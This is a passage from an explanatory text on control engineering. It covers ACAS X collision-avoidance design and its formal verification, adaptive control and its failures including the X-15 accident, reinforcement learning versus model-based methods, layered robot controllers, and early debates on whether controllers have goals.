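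TCAS II projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a large set of hand-written rules. In 2002 two aircraft carrying TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) says that reversing the other aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it. Engineers later added a rule for this case. Such repairs are difficult because, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, only a small group of people really understand the TCAS pseudocode. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009 and issued its *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* in 2012.

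### State, advisories and costs

*Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes an early version from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. That version assumes a head-on encounter and has five state variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rate of each aircraft, the time to closest horizontal approach, and the status of the current advisory. The grid over these variables has 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 points, or about 8.7 million.

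Once a second, the controller can advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or give no advisory. It can later reverse the advisory or strengthen it to 2,500. The model gives both aircraft small random vertical accelerations when they are not following an advisory.

The simplest pilot model assumes that the pilot responds exactly five seconds after an initial advisory, or three seconds after a changed one. Radar records show that real pilots' response times vary, so the designers also tried a model in which the pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second, for an average delay of five seconds. In one version, a pilot who receives a reversal may keep following the old advisory for a while. The optimal policy then issues reversals in a wider range of situations, to give the pilot more time.

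The system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The penalty is 0.01 for a first alert, 0.01 for reversing an advisory and 0.009 for strengthening one, while each second without an advisory brings a reward of 0.0001. The designers call these numbers somewhat arbitrary. With them, the system would accept roughly a 1% risk of a near collision to avoid an alert.

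### The table and its use in flight

Dynamic programming starts from the moment of closest approach and fills a table with the expected cost of every advisory at every grid point. Computing the table for the early version took less than a minute on one processor core.

Adding horizontal motion directly would have produced a table of more than a terabyte. Since the advisories affect only vertical motion, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos split the problem into two tables. One gives the probability of each time at which the intruder could come within 500 feet horizontally, and the other gives the cost of each advisory for each of those times. The tables take up about 500 megabytes together, and the aircraft's computer combines them in flight.

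The sensors are noisy, so the computer keeps a belief state, averages each advisory's cost over it, and issues the advisory with the lowest average. This is an approximation because it assumes the exact state will be known at the next step, and so ignores how an action might improve the controller's information. That probably matters little here, since the radio tracks the intruder whatever advisory the pilot receives.

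### A small encounter by hand

A textbook example, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, reduces the problem to three actions and two penalties. An even smaller version can be worked by hand. Each step lasts 8 seconds, and an advisory moves our aircraft 200 feet up or down in that time. The intruder climbs 200 feet with probability 1/4, descends 200 feet with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays level. The penalty is 0.01 for each step with an advisory and 1 for being at the same altitude when the aircraft meet.

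| Our height above the intruder | 8 s left: no advisory | 8 s left: climb | 16 s left: no advisory | 16 s left: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ft | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.135 | 0.080 |
| 200 ft | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.070 | 0.0125 |
| 400 ft | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |

At equal altitude with 8 seconds left, a climb fails only if the intruder climbs too, so its expected penalty is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The figures for 16 seconds assume the system makes the best choice at 8 seconds. For example, staying silent when 200 feet above has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.07.

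Suppose we are 400 feet above the intruder with 16 seconds left. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.0025 and advising a climb has one of 0.01, so the controller stays silent. If the sensors leave a 20% chance that the gap is only 200 feet, the expected cost of silence rises to 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.016, while that of a climb rises only to 0.0105. The controller now advises a climb, even though silence is still better in the most likely state. The decision changes once the probability of the 200-foot gap reaches about 12%.

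The full-sized controller makes the same comparison. In one simulated head-on encounter, it waited to alert until advising a descent had a lower expected cost (0.012) than staying silent (0.013) or advising a climb (0.020). It later strengthened the descent advisory, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. TCAS alerted eleven seconds earlier and advised a climb, but it had to reverse that advisory, and the vertical separation was only 94 feet.

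### Simulated comparison with TCAS II

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran both systems on several sets of a million simulated encounters. The table gives results per million.

| Encounter model | Near collisions, new logic | Near collisions, TCAS | Alerts, new logic | Alerts, TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, random vertical motion | 3 | 169 | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Three dimensions, random motion | 2 | 101 | 540,113 | 994,640 |
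| Statistical model from nine months of radar data | 875 | 11,300 | 932,000 | 929,000 |

The random-motion tests give the new logic an advantage because they generate vertical motion the way its designers assumed. The radar-based test is more convincing. It used the early head-on version of the logic, whose model differed considerably from the simulated traffic, and near collisions still fell by more than 90% with about the same number of alerts. None of these figures estimates the risk on an ordinary flight, since the simulations deliberately bring aircraft close together.

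A later, tuned version had a smaller advantage. Kochenderfer and colleagues report a risk ratio of 0.0480 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it, so the risk was 46% lower with ACAS X than with TCAS. The article also gives a safety improvement of 54%, which appears to be the share of the risk that remained. The overall alert rate fell by 40%.

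The team also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters that had triggered TCAS alerts. Many such alerts are unnecessary, and about half of those recorded in the United States came from aircraft flying safely with a planned 500-foot vertical gap. ACAS X cut alerts by 56% in these encounters and by 78% where the planned gap was 1,000 feet. But because every replayed encounter had triggered a TCAS alert, the results can't be used to estimate how often ACAS X would alert when TCAS did not.

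On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS, an increase of about 37%. The designers hadn't modelled these approaches explicitly, so nothing in the optimisation marked two aircraft flying side by side towards neighbouring runways as normal traffic.

The tuning took six rounds of simulation, and after each round experts examined the system's behaviour and asked for changes. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) treats acceptability to pilots as a design aim alongside safety. The team judged the cost function by the behaviour it produced, so the function was partly a result of the design process.

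### Flight tests, standards and deployment

For the first flight test, planned for 2013, the FAA intended to replace the TCAS unit in one of its own aircraft with a prototype and fly it against intruders with and without TCAS. In 2018, the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a joint standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, and Xo, a variant for special operations such as parallel approaches. Standards for large unmanned aircraft (Xu) and small ones (sXu) followed in 2020 and 2022. MGHPCC's *ACAS X* also lists Xr, for helicopters and urban air mobility.

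A standard lets manufacturers certify equipment, but it doesn't require airlines to replace working TCAS II units, which most airliners still carry. The risk reductions above come from simulation. Near collisions are so rare that confirming a 46% reduction in a mixed fleet would take many years of flying.

US lawmakers have meanwhile concentrated on ADS-B In, which receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. House and Senate negotiators agreed on requirements for it in November 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). ACAS X can use this data, but the receiver doesn't itself choose advisories.

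### Safe regions for advisories

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a development version of the airliner table. No advisory can prevent every collision, because two aircraft may already be too close to avoid each other. The researchers therefore asked in which situations a given advisory is safe if the pilot follows it and the intruder flies straight.

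An aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb. A pilot who responds at once, accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity, reaches a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute after 3.1 seconds and has gained 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. An intruder at the original altitude is in the safe region if it will take longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. If the pilot takes three seconds to respond, the model allows for downward acceleration of up to a third of gravity during the delay, and the required time rises to about 17 seconds.

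Jeannin and colleagues wrote these regions as formulas with symbols for speeds, delays and accelerations. They then proved in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, that no near collision occurs if the controller issues only advisories that pass the test, however often it changes them. The European Train Control System proof uses the inequality for a train's stopping distance in the same way.

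The test has two forms, which Jeannin and colleagues proved equivalent. One refers to every future moment, which suits the proof, and the other is an explicit formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses ACAS X to show how an engineer can transfer a safety proof from one form to the other without starting again.

The explicit formula made it possible to compare the safe regions with the table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. With a three-second pilot delay, at 97.7% of them either the table's advisory was safe or no safe advisory existed. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table gave an advisory outside the safe region although a safe one existed.

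The 97.7% includes situations where no advisory would be safe, so it overstates the share of the table that is safe. The grid also covers many combinations that rarely occur, so the 2.3% does not measure the chance of bad advice on a flight. The model assumes that the pilot follows one advisory for ever, whereas ACAS X would later correct many of the bad ones.

Some counterexamples were real faults. In one, our aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they pass each other's altitude after 12 seconds and are more than 700 feet apart vertically when they come within 500 feet horizontally. But the table advises "do not climb", so our aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting altitude, and the intruder descends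 to that altitude after 21 seconds, just as the two meet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the ACAS X team began to improve them.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight and models the encounter as a hybrid game in which the two pilots decide independently. This is closer to real encounters, where the intruder may also manoeuvre.

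### Why an optimal policy can be unsafe

Even a perfect solution to the optimisation problem can allow avoidable collisions. Suppose the intruder in the small encounter above also has a 0.5% chance of climbing 400 feet in the last 8 seconds. If we are 400 feet above it, silence has an expected cost of 0.005. A climb would prevent every collision but costs 0.01, so the optimal policy is to stay silent. Raising the cost of a collision above 2 would change this decision, but it would also produce more alerts elsewhere, and pilots who receive too many may stop complying.

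The "do not climb" example is different because the numbers going into the decision were wrong. Changing the cost of a collision would not reliably correct a bad estimate of when two aircraft will meet. Interpolation is another source of error. Between grid points, ACAS X averages the stored costs, so an advisory can be best in the middle of a cell even if it isn't best at any corner. Checking only the grid points therefore can't prove the whole policy safe.

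Jeannin and colleagues discussed several remedies with the developers. The optimisation could assign a prohibitive penalty to advisories outside the safe regions, or a monitor could check each advisory in flight and replace an unsafe one, as a safety filter does. The monitor offers the stronger guarantee if the aircraft behave as the model assumes, but it adds another component to certify.

### Neural networks for unmanned aircraft

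ACAS Xu advises turns. Its table takes up more than two gigabytes, which is too much for some avionics. Kyle Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the table in less than three megabytes. The prototype has 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. The networks give plausible advice between their training points, but testing them at individual points can't rule out bad advice elsewhere.

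In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a given range. Each of the 300 units in one of these networks passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units pass on their input and which output zero, the network is a set of linear equations, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex begins with the linear constraints and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to.

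With Reluplex, the researchers proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, over a specified range of distances and speeds. They also found an input for which one network broke a different requirement, to either continue a weak left turn or end the advisory. ReluVal, published in 2018, tracks the range of values each unit can take and was on average about 200 times faster than Reluplex on these networks.

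These proofs cover one network output at a time, but safety depends on a whole sequence of turns. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance and an intruder flying straight, they found collisions. Their result applies to the early neural-network prototype, not to the certified table.

### Conditions that made the design possible

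A few state variables were enough because the airliner version gives only vertical advice and usually deals with one intruder at a time. Adding a second intruder's altitude, vertical rate and timing to the early grid would increase it from 8.7 million points to about 158 billion. The designers instead compute costs for each intruder separately and combine them, so the joint decision is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

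The failure condition was also unusually clear. The 500-foot and 100-foot limits defined the event that the optimisation penalised and the proof had to rule out. By contrast, the designers of the braking logic in the Warsaw accident had only a proxy for the condition that mattered.

Finally, aircraft had been tracked by radar and flying with TCAS for decades. Recordings of those flights gave the ACAS X team data on how aircraft move and how pilots respond to advisories, as well as more than 100,000 encounters on which to test a new policy before anyone flew with it.

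## Controllers that learn or adapt to an unknown plant

The designers of ACAS X built their model of the plant from decades of radar recordings. Many designers have no such model, or one that goes out of date. An aircraft responds more weakly to its control surfaces in thin air, and a robot arm moves differently when it picks up a load. A PID controller runs without a model, but its gains suit the conditions it was tuned in. Bellman's recursion requires the function f and the probabilities of the disturbances.

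Adaptive control and reinforcement learning both deal with controlling an unknown plant. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) trace the differences between them to the settings in which they developed. Adaptive controllers had to keep physical plants stable while adjusting themselves, so their designers put stability before optimality. Reinforcement learning developed mostly in simulators, which can run millions of trials and where a crash does no physical damage.

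### Adaptive control with one unknown

Take the plant x' = ax + u, where x should be zero and the designer does not know a. If a is positive, x runs away when left alone. Proportional feedback, u = −kx, turns the equation into x' = (a − k)x, so x dies out if k is larger than a. Since the designer cannot tell how large that is, the controller adjusts the gain while it runs:

u = −kx

k' = γx²

The gain k rises as long as x differs from zero, at a rate the designer sets with γ. With a = 3, γ = 16, and x starting at 1 and k at 0, x grows at first because the gain is still too small. After 0.14 seconds, k passes 3 and x peaks at 1.25. After one second, x is down to 0.03, and k levels off at 8.

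To prove that this works for every a, let k* = a + 1, a gain that would certainly be large enough, and consider

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

Its rate of change is

V' = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x²

V is therefore a Lyapunov function. It never increases, so x and k stay bounded. It also decreases at a rate of x² and cannot fall below zero, so x must converge to zero. Only the proof uses k*, so the designer doesn't need to know a.

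The same argument shows that an adaptive controller can make a plant follow commands. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies how the plant should respond, for example x_m' = −x_m + r for a command r. The controller applies u = −kx + r and adjusts the gain by k' = γex, where e = x − x_m is the gap between the actual and desired states. Replacing x²/2 in V with e²/2 gives V' = −e², so the gap converges to zero.

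Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, explain that engineers arrived at such proofs after an early failure. The MIT rule of 1958 moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error, but it could make the loop unstable if the adjustment lagged too far behind the error. The Lyapunov-based rules require that some fixed gain can produce the desired behaviour and that the designer knows the sign of the input's effect. If the actuator in the example were wired backwards, raising k would make x run away faster.

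### Persistent excitation

In the example, k settled at 8, although a gain of 4 would have matched k*. If x starts at 0.5 instead of 1, k settles at 6.6. The final gain therefore does not reveal a, because the adjustment ends once x is zero, whatever the gain is.

When the cruise control from the classical section holds the car at a steady 20 m/s, the engine supplies 1000 N. That fits a level road with 50 N of drag for each m/s, but it also fits 40 N of drag for each m/s and a hill that pulls the car back with 200 N. Data collected at 20 m/s cannot distinguish the two explanations, however long the car holds that speed. At 10 m/s the engine would need 500 N in the first case and 600 N in the second, so changing speed would show which is correct.

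Persistent excitation is the condition that the signals keep varying enough to do this. Let the vector φ(t) contain the signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here the speed and the constant 1. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI, from t to t + T, for every t

where I is the identity matrix. In this two-parameter case, the determinant of the integral must stay above some positive number. Two seconds at 20 m/s give the matrix [800 40; 40 2], whose determinant is zero. One second at 20 m/s and one at 10 give [500 30; 30 2], with a determinant of 100.

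According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the estimates converge to the true parameters if and only if this condition holds, but the plant can follow its commands without it. This is useful because a cruise control, for example, should not keep changing speed to measure its drag. Dual control involves the same conflict between steering the plant and testing it. Without enough excitation, however, the controller's parameters may wander during a long quiet period until the loop suddenly oscillates. The oscillation supplies the missing excitation, the parameters recover, and the cycle can start again. Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, lists this "bursting" among the field's unexpected instabilities.

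### Rohrs's counterexample

The Lyapunov proof above assumes that the equation for the plant has the right form and that the sensor is exact. Suppose the sensor responds 0.05 seconds late and picks up 60-hertz mains hum with an amplitude of 0.1. With a fixed gain of 8, the loop would remain stable. But the adaptive rule squares the reading, and a square is never negative, so the hum alone raises the gain by an average of 16 × 0.1²/2 = 0.08 per second. With this delay, the loop becomes unstable when the gain k exceeds about 29.5. Starting from 8, the gain reaches that level in four and a half minutes, while x stays close to zero and gives no sign of a problem.

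*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) demonstrated this kind of failure for the leading algorithms of the time. The designer's model included the simulated plant's one slow mode but left out two well-damped modes about fifteen times faster. The plant is stable with a fixed feedback gain of up to about 17, and the adaptive controller's gain started at 0.65. When Rohrs and colleagues added a modest sine wave to the output, the plant appeared to settle into a small steady oscillation, but the gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect but took longer.

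A sine wave in the command could also destabilise the loop, but only near certain frequencies. It did so at 16.1 rad/s, where the loop's lag reaches 180°, but not at 8 rad/s. A designer can keep such commands out. The drift is more serious because disturbances of any frequency cause it. Making them smaller only slows the drift, which takes four times as long when the disturbance is halved. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should use these algorithms only where they could guarantee stable control by other means, possibly by switching to a known backup controller.

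In a commentary printed with the paper, Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment". His advice was "don't fit a model to bad data", which meant monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding a test signal or switching off the adaptation.

### Changes to the adaptive rule

Control theorists responded with several changes to the adaptive rule. The table applies them to the plant with a = 3.

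| Change | Rule in the example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Keep k fixed while the reading is below 0.2 | Hum of height 0.1 causes no drift | Small errors can persist |
| Leakage | k' = 16x² − 0.1k | k cannot drift off to infinity | x settles near 0.14 instead of 0 |
| Projection | Keep k between 0 and 20 | k stays within limits known in advance | The designer needs a range that contains a suitable gain |
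| Test signal | Add a varying command | Estimates converge and tolerate some model error | The plant never rests |

Leakage leaves an error because it keeps pulling k down. k stops falling only when x is large enough to push it up equally fast, which happens at k = 3 and 16x² = 0.3. Vernade and colleagues warn that with leakage or projection, the size of the remaining error can depend on quantities the designer doesn't know. They describe a newer method, deadzone-adapted disturbance suppression, that can make the error as small as the designer likes even when the parameters are very uncertain.

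A test signal is a less reliable remedy than the others. Rohrs and colleagues call it part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff" because it may allow only an extremely small model error, and because high-frequency signals can themselves cause the instability.

Projection has the clearest answer to the counterexample. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps all signals bounded, for any command, under a class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The proof covers plants that the designer models with a single state variable. Bounded signals can still be much too large for the hardware, so the result rules out a runaway but does not guarantee good control.

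### The X-15 crash

An adaptive controller designed before the Lyapunov-based rules were in use contributed to the loss of the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that broke up in flight on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. It remains the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight controller, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

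The controller, the Honeywell MH-96, had no model of the aircraft's changing aerodynamics. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it raised its gains until the aircraft showed signs of oscillating at about half a cycle per second, and then lowered them. This design kept the loop close to instability to get the fastest response at every speed and altitude. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains.

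Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned sideways. Adams probably misread an instrument that had two display modes, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. After three turns it came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

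Engineers had known that the MH-96 adaptive controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting the mission when the malfunctions became clear. Recovery might still have been possible when the oscillation began, and Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96.

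Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, representing the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The MH-96 lost control, while a modern adaptive controller that used a reference model and allowed for actuator limits completed the manoeuvre. They claim that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe. The simulation does not support so broad a claim, because the real fault also affected the instruments and the pilot's decisions, and the simulation did not reproduce the recovery from the spin.

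NASA has since returned to a similar idea with more caution. The flight controller for its Space Launch System, a heavy rocket, adds an adaptive part to a conventional fixed-gain controller. The adaptive part raises the overall gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers the gain when it detects oscillation at unwanted frequencies. NASA (2015) describes tests in 2013 in which an F/A-18 jet, programmed to respond like the rocket, flew more than 100 trajectories with this software.

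### Reinforcement learning as approximate dynamic programming

The designer of an adaptive controller specifies the desired behaviour as a target or a reference model. In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a cost function instead, and the controller must learn which behaviour keeps the cost low. Reinforcement learning solves the same problem as dynamic programming, but it estimates from experience what Bellman's recursion calculates from a model.

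In the factory pump example from the section on stochastic control, the pump is faulty and two days remain. Running it on both days costs 20, while replacing it has an expected cost of 17, which the designer calculated from a known failure probability. A controller that doesn't know this probability can instead estimate the expected cost by replacing the pump on many occasions and averaging the totals. Each total is 15, or 25 if the new pump fails overnight. If the controller has tried this only five times, there is a 6% chance that three or more of the new pumps failed. The average would then be at least 21, and the controller would wrongly prefer to keep the faulty pump.

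With longer horizons, waiting for the final total wastes data. Temporal-difference learning uses the current estimate for the next state in its place:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (cost + estimate for next state − old estimate)

Suppose the estimate for replacing the pump is 18, the controller pays 15, and its estimate for a healthy pump on the last day is 2. The new total is 15 + 2 = 17, so a step size α of 0.1 moves the estimate from 18 to 17.9. This update is Bellman's recursion with one observed outcome in place of the average over all outcomes, and it uses small steps to reduce the effect of chance.

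A table of estimates becomes too large for most plants, so current methods use neural networks. In an actor-critic algorithm, the critic network estimates the long-run cost or reward of each action, and the actor is the policy. The algorithm repeatedly fits the critic to recent experience, then shifts the actor towards actions with better estimates. Vernade and colleagues describe this as approximate policy iteration. Exact policy iteration, which fully evaluates each policy before improving it, eventually reaches an optimal policy.

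The approximation matters most for stability. For a linear plant with a quadratic cost, the exact cost-to-go is also a Lyapunov function. For the boat that holds its position, the cost-to-go is 1.618x². Without drift, each step multiplies x by 0.382, so the cost-to-go falls to 0.236x², and this decrease equals the cost of the step. A learned critic is slightly wrong almost everywhere, so the decrease may fail in some states, and a few such states are enough to invalidate the proof. Annaswamy and Fradkov call proving the stability of such controllers a difficult task, which few works had attempted by 2021. Stability is similarly hard to prove for adaptive controllers that contain neural networks, and most proofs allow only the last layer of the network to change.

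### Learning a model or learning only a policy

A controller can use its experience to fit a model of the plant and then plan with that model, or it can estimate costs or improve its policy directly, without a model. Practitioners commonly expect the model-based approach to need less data and the model-free approach to perform better in the end, because model errors cannot affect it.

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, mathematically compared how much data a model-based and a model-free method need. Both methods use data from a linear plant running under a fixed policy to estimate the policy's cost-to-go. The model-based method fits the plant's equation by least squares and calculates the cost-to-go from it. The model-free method is a form of temporal-difference learning.

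A one-dimensional example is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k), with noise of variance 1 and a cost of x² per step. Apart from a constant, the true cost-to-go is 1.333x². After a large number of steps T, the squared error in the estimated coefficient of x² averages 2.37/T for the model-based method and 11.56/T for the model-free one. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 therefore takes about 240 steps with the model-based method and 1,160 with the model-free one.

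The gap widens with the size of the plant. For a family of plants with n state variables, Tu and Recht proved that the squared error grows at most as n² with the model-based method and at least as n³ with the model-free one. With ten times as many variables, the ratio between the two errors therefore grows by a further factor of about ten. Tu and Recht also proved that no method can improve on n² for this family by more than a constant factor. The model-free method does worse even though the comparison favours it by supplying the true average cost.

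They found a similar gap when the task was finding a good policy. The model-free method here was policy gradient, which adds random variations to the actions and shifts the policy towards those that turn out well. For this result they had to assume that control effort carries no penalty and that the input can cancel the state completely.

Later work has strengthened the case for fitting a model when the plant is linear. In 2019 Horia Mania, Tu and Recht showed that a controller designed as if the fitted model were correct loses very little performance when the model's error is small. Halving a small error cuts the loss to about a quarter. In 2020 Max Simchowitz and Dylan Foster proved that if a controller has to learn while it runs, its total performance loss must grow at least as fast as the square root of the running time. The same design achieves this rate if a little random noise is added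 to the inputs.

In all these results, the model-based method starts with an equation of the right form. Nobody has such an equation for a robot hand folding a shirt, where friction and contact forces change abruptly. Model-free learning is more attractive there, especially if a simulator can supply the trials.

### Layered controllers in current robots

A robot can also combine methods that work at different speeds. Vernade and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. An actor-critic algorithm learned how to run, while a lower-level adaptive controller kept the joints on their target paths when the robot's dynamics changed. With both methods, the robot ran well and continued to adapt.

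Many robots of 2025 and 2026 have a similar division, with a vision-language-action model at the top. This large neural network takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It is too slow to control motors directly, so it sets targets for faster control loops below it.

The company Physical Intelligence published the model π0 in late 2024. The model computes 50 successive joint targets at a time. A robot that takes 50 targets a second carries out 25 of them before π0 computes a new batch from fresh images, while motor controllers track each target. Like model predictive control, π0 plans ahead and replans often, but it does not search through the predictions of an explicit model. The arm moves for half a second at a time without new visual information, and in that time an object sliding at 0.2 m/s travels 10 cm.

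In November 2025 the company presented a successor, π*0.6, which it had improved by reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts, with a learned critic. The company reported success rates above 90% on most of its tasks, which included making espresso and assembling boxes. Earlier that year, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had tested a version of π0 in their own laboratory in more than 300 trials. It succeeded in roughly 20 to 50% of attempts at simple tasks, misjudged heights, and sometimes froze halfway through a task. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the company trained its newer model on the tasks it was tested on, while the Pennsylvania group gave the older one unfamiliar objects and surroundings. They do suggest that a success rate on a developer's chosen tasks is a poor guide to how a robot will perform elsewhere.

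Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, separates the layers more sharply. Its Helix system of February 2025 uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a much smaller network to turn the result into upper-body movements 200 times a second. A version from January 2026 adds a third network, trained in simulation, that keeps the whole body balanced 1,000 times a second. In June 2025 Figure reported that a Helix robot sorting parcels took about 4 seconds per parcel and positioned the label correctly for the scanner about 95% of the time. At that pace, around 45 parcels an hour would have the label in the wrong position.

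A sorting centre can send those parcels round again, but mistakes in other workplaces can be more serious. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements, which could be deadly in a hospital. They describe versatile AI robots as still "glitchy" in November 2026.

π0 and Helix also differ from an adaptive controller because their networks are trained beforehand and stay fixed while the robot works. If a gearbox wears out, feedback can correct some of the error, and training on varied conditions may have prepared the network for the rest. But the network's parameters, unlike k in the adaptive rule, don't change in response until the developers retrain the model.

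## Whether a controller has beliefs and goals

Engineers often say that a thermostat is trying to keep a room at 20 degrees, or that a cruise control thinks the car is going too slowly. People have argued since the 1940s about whether such sentences are ever literally true. Many of the examples in that argument come from control theory, as do a few relevant theorems.

### Purpose as negative feedback

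Many scientists distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to let a future goal cause a present action. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) removed this difficulty by tying purpose to negative feedback. In the paper's sense, a machine pursues a goal if the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does. The gap exists now, so nothing has to act backwards in time. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

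The definition excludes many machines. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its hands don't move towards a final condition. A gun serves only the purpose of whoever fires it, whereas a torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose of its own. The closed-loop cruise control is purposeful by this test and the fixed throttle is not, although both can hold the same speed on a level road.

Rosenblueth and colleagues compared machines with patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills, much as the output of a badly damped feedback loop does.

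They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also count a snake's strike as purposeful, although it is too fast to be corrected on the way. They reconcile the two by requiring only some signal from the goal at some time. By that standard, an open-loop controller that takes one measurement before it starts would also count as purposeful.

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, applied the idea to all behaviour in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Powers held that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values, and that higher control loops act by setting the reference values of lower ones. The cruise control with the faulty speedometer shows why the theory refers to perceptions, since it kept the reading at 65 mph while the car did 61.9. Powers later placed this work, with that of Rosenblueth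 and colleagues, between B. F. Skinner's behaviourism and Abraham Maslow's psychology of self-actualisation.

The theory includes a test for what a system controls. The experimenter disturbs a variable and compares the effect with the one expected if nothing were controlling it. A hill that exerts a 500 N backward force should slow the car from the classical section by 10 m/s, so if the car returns to 20 m/s, something is probably controlling its speed. Observing a system without disturbing it can be misleading. For example, in a house with a good thermostat, the fuel burned shows no correlation with the indoor temperature, so an observer might conclude that the furnace has no effect on the temperature.

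### The thermostat debate

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, ascribed beliefs and a goal to a simple thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature and on when it is a degree below. McCarthy ascribes to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (the room should be OK), but no beliefs about the weather or even about whether the heat is on.

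McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. The ascribed beliefs should be fairly consistent, change sensibly with new observations, and explain the machine's actions as means to its goals. There should also be as few of them as possible, so we would not ascribe any to a stone.

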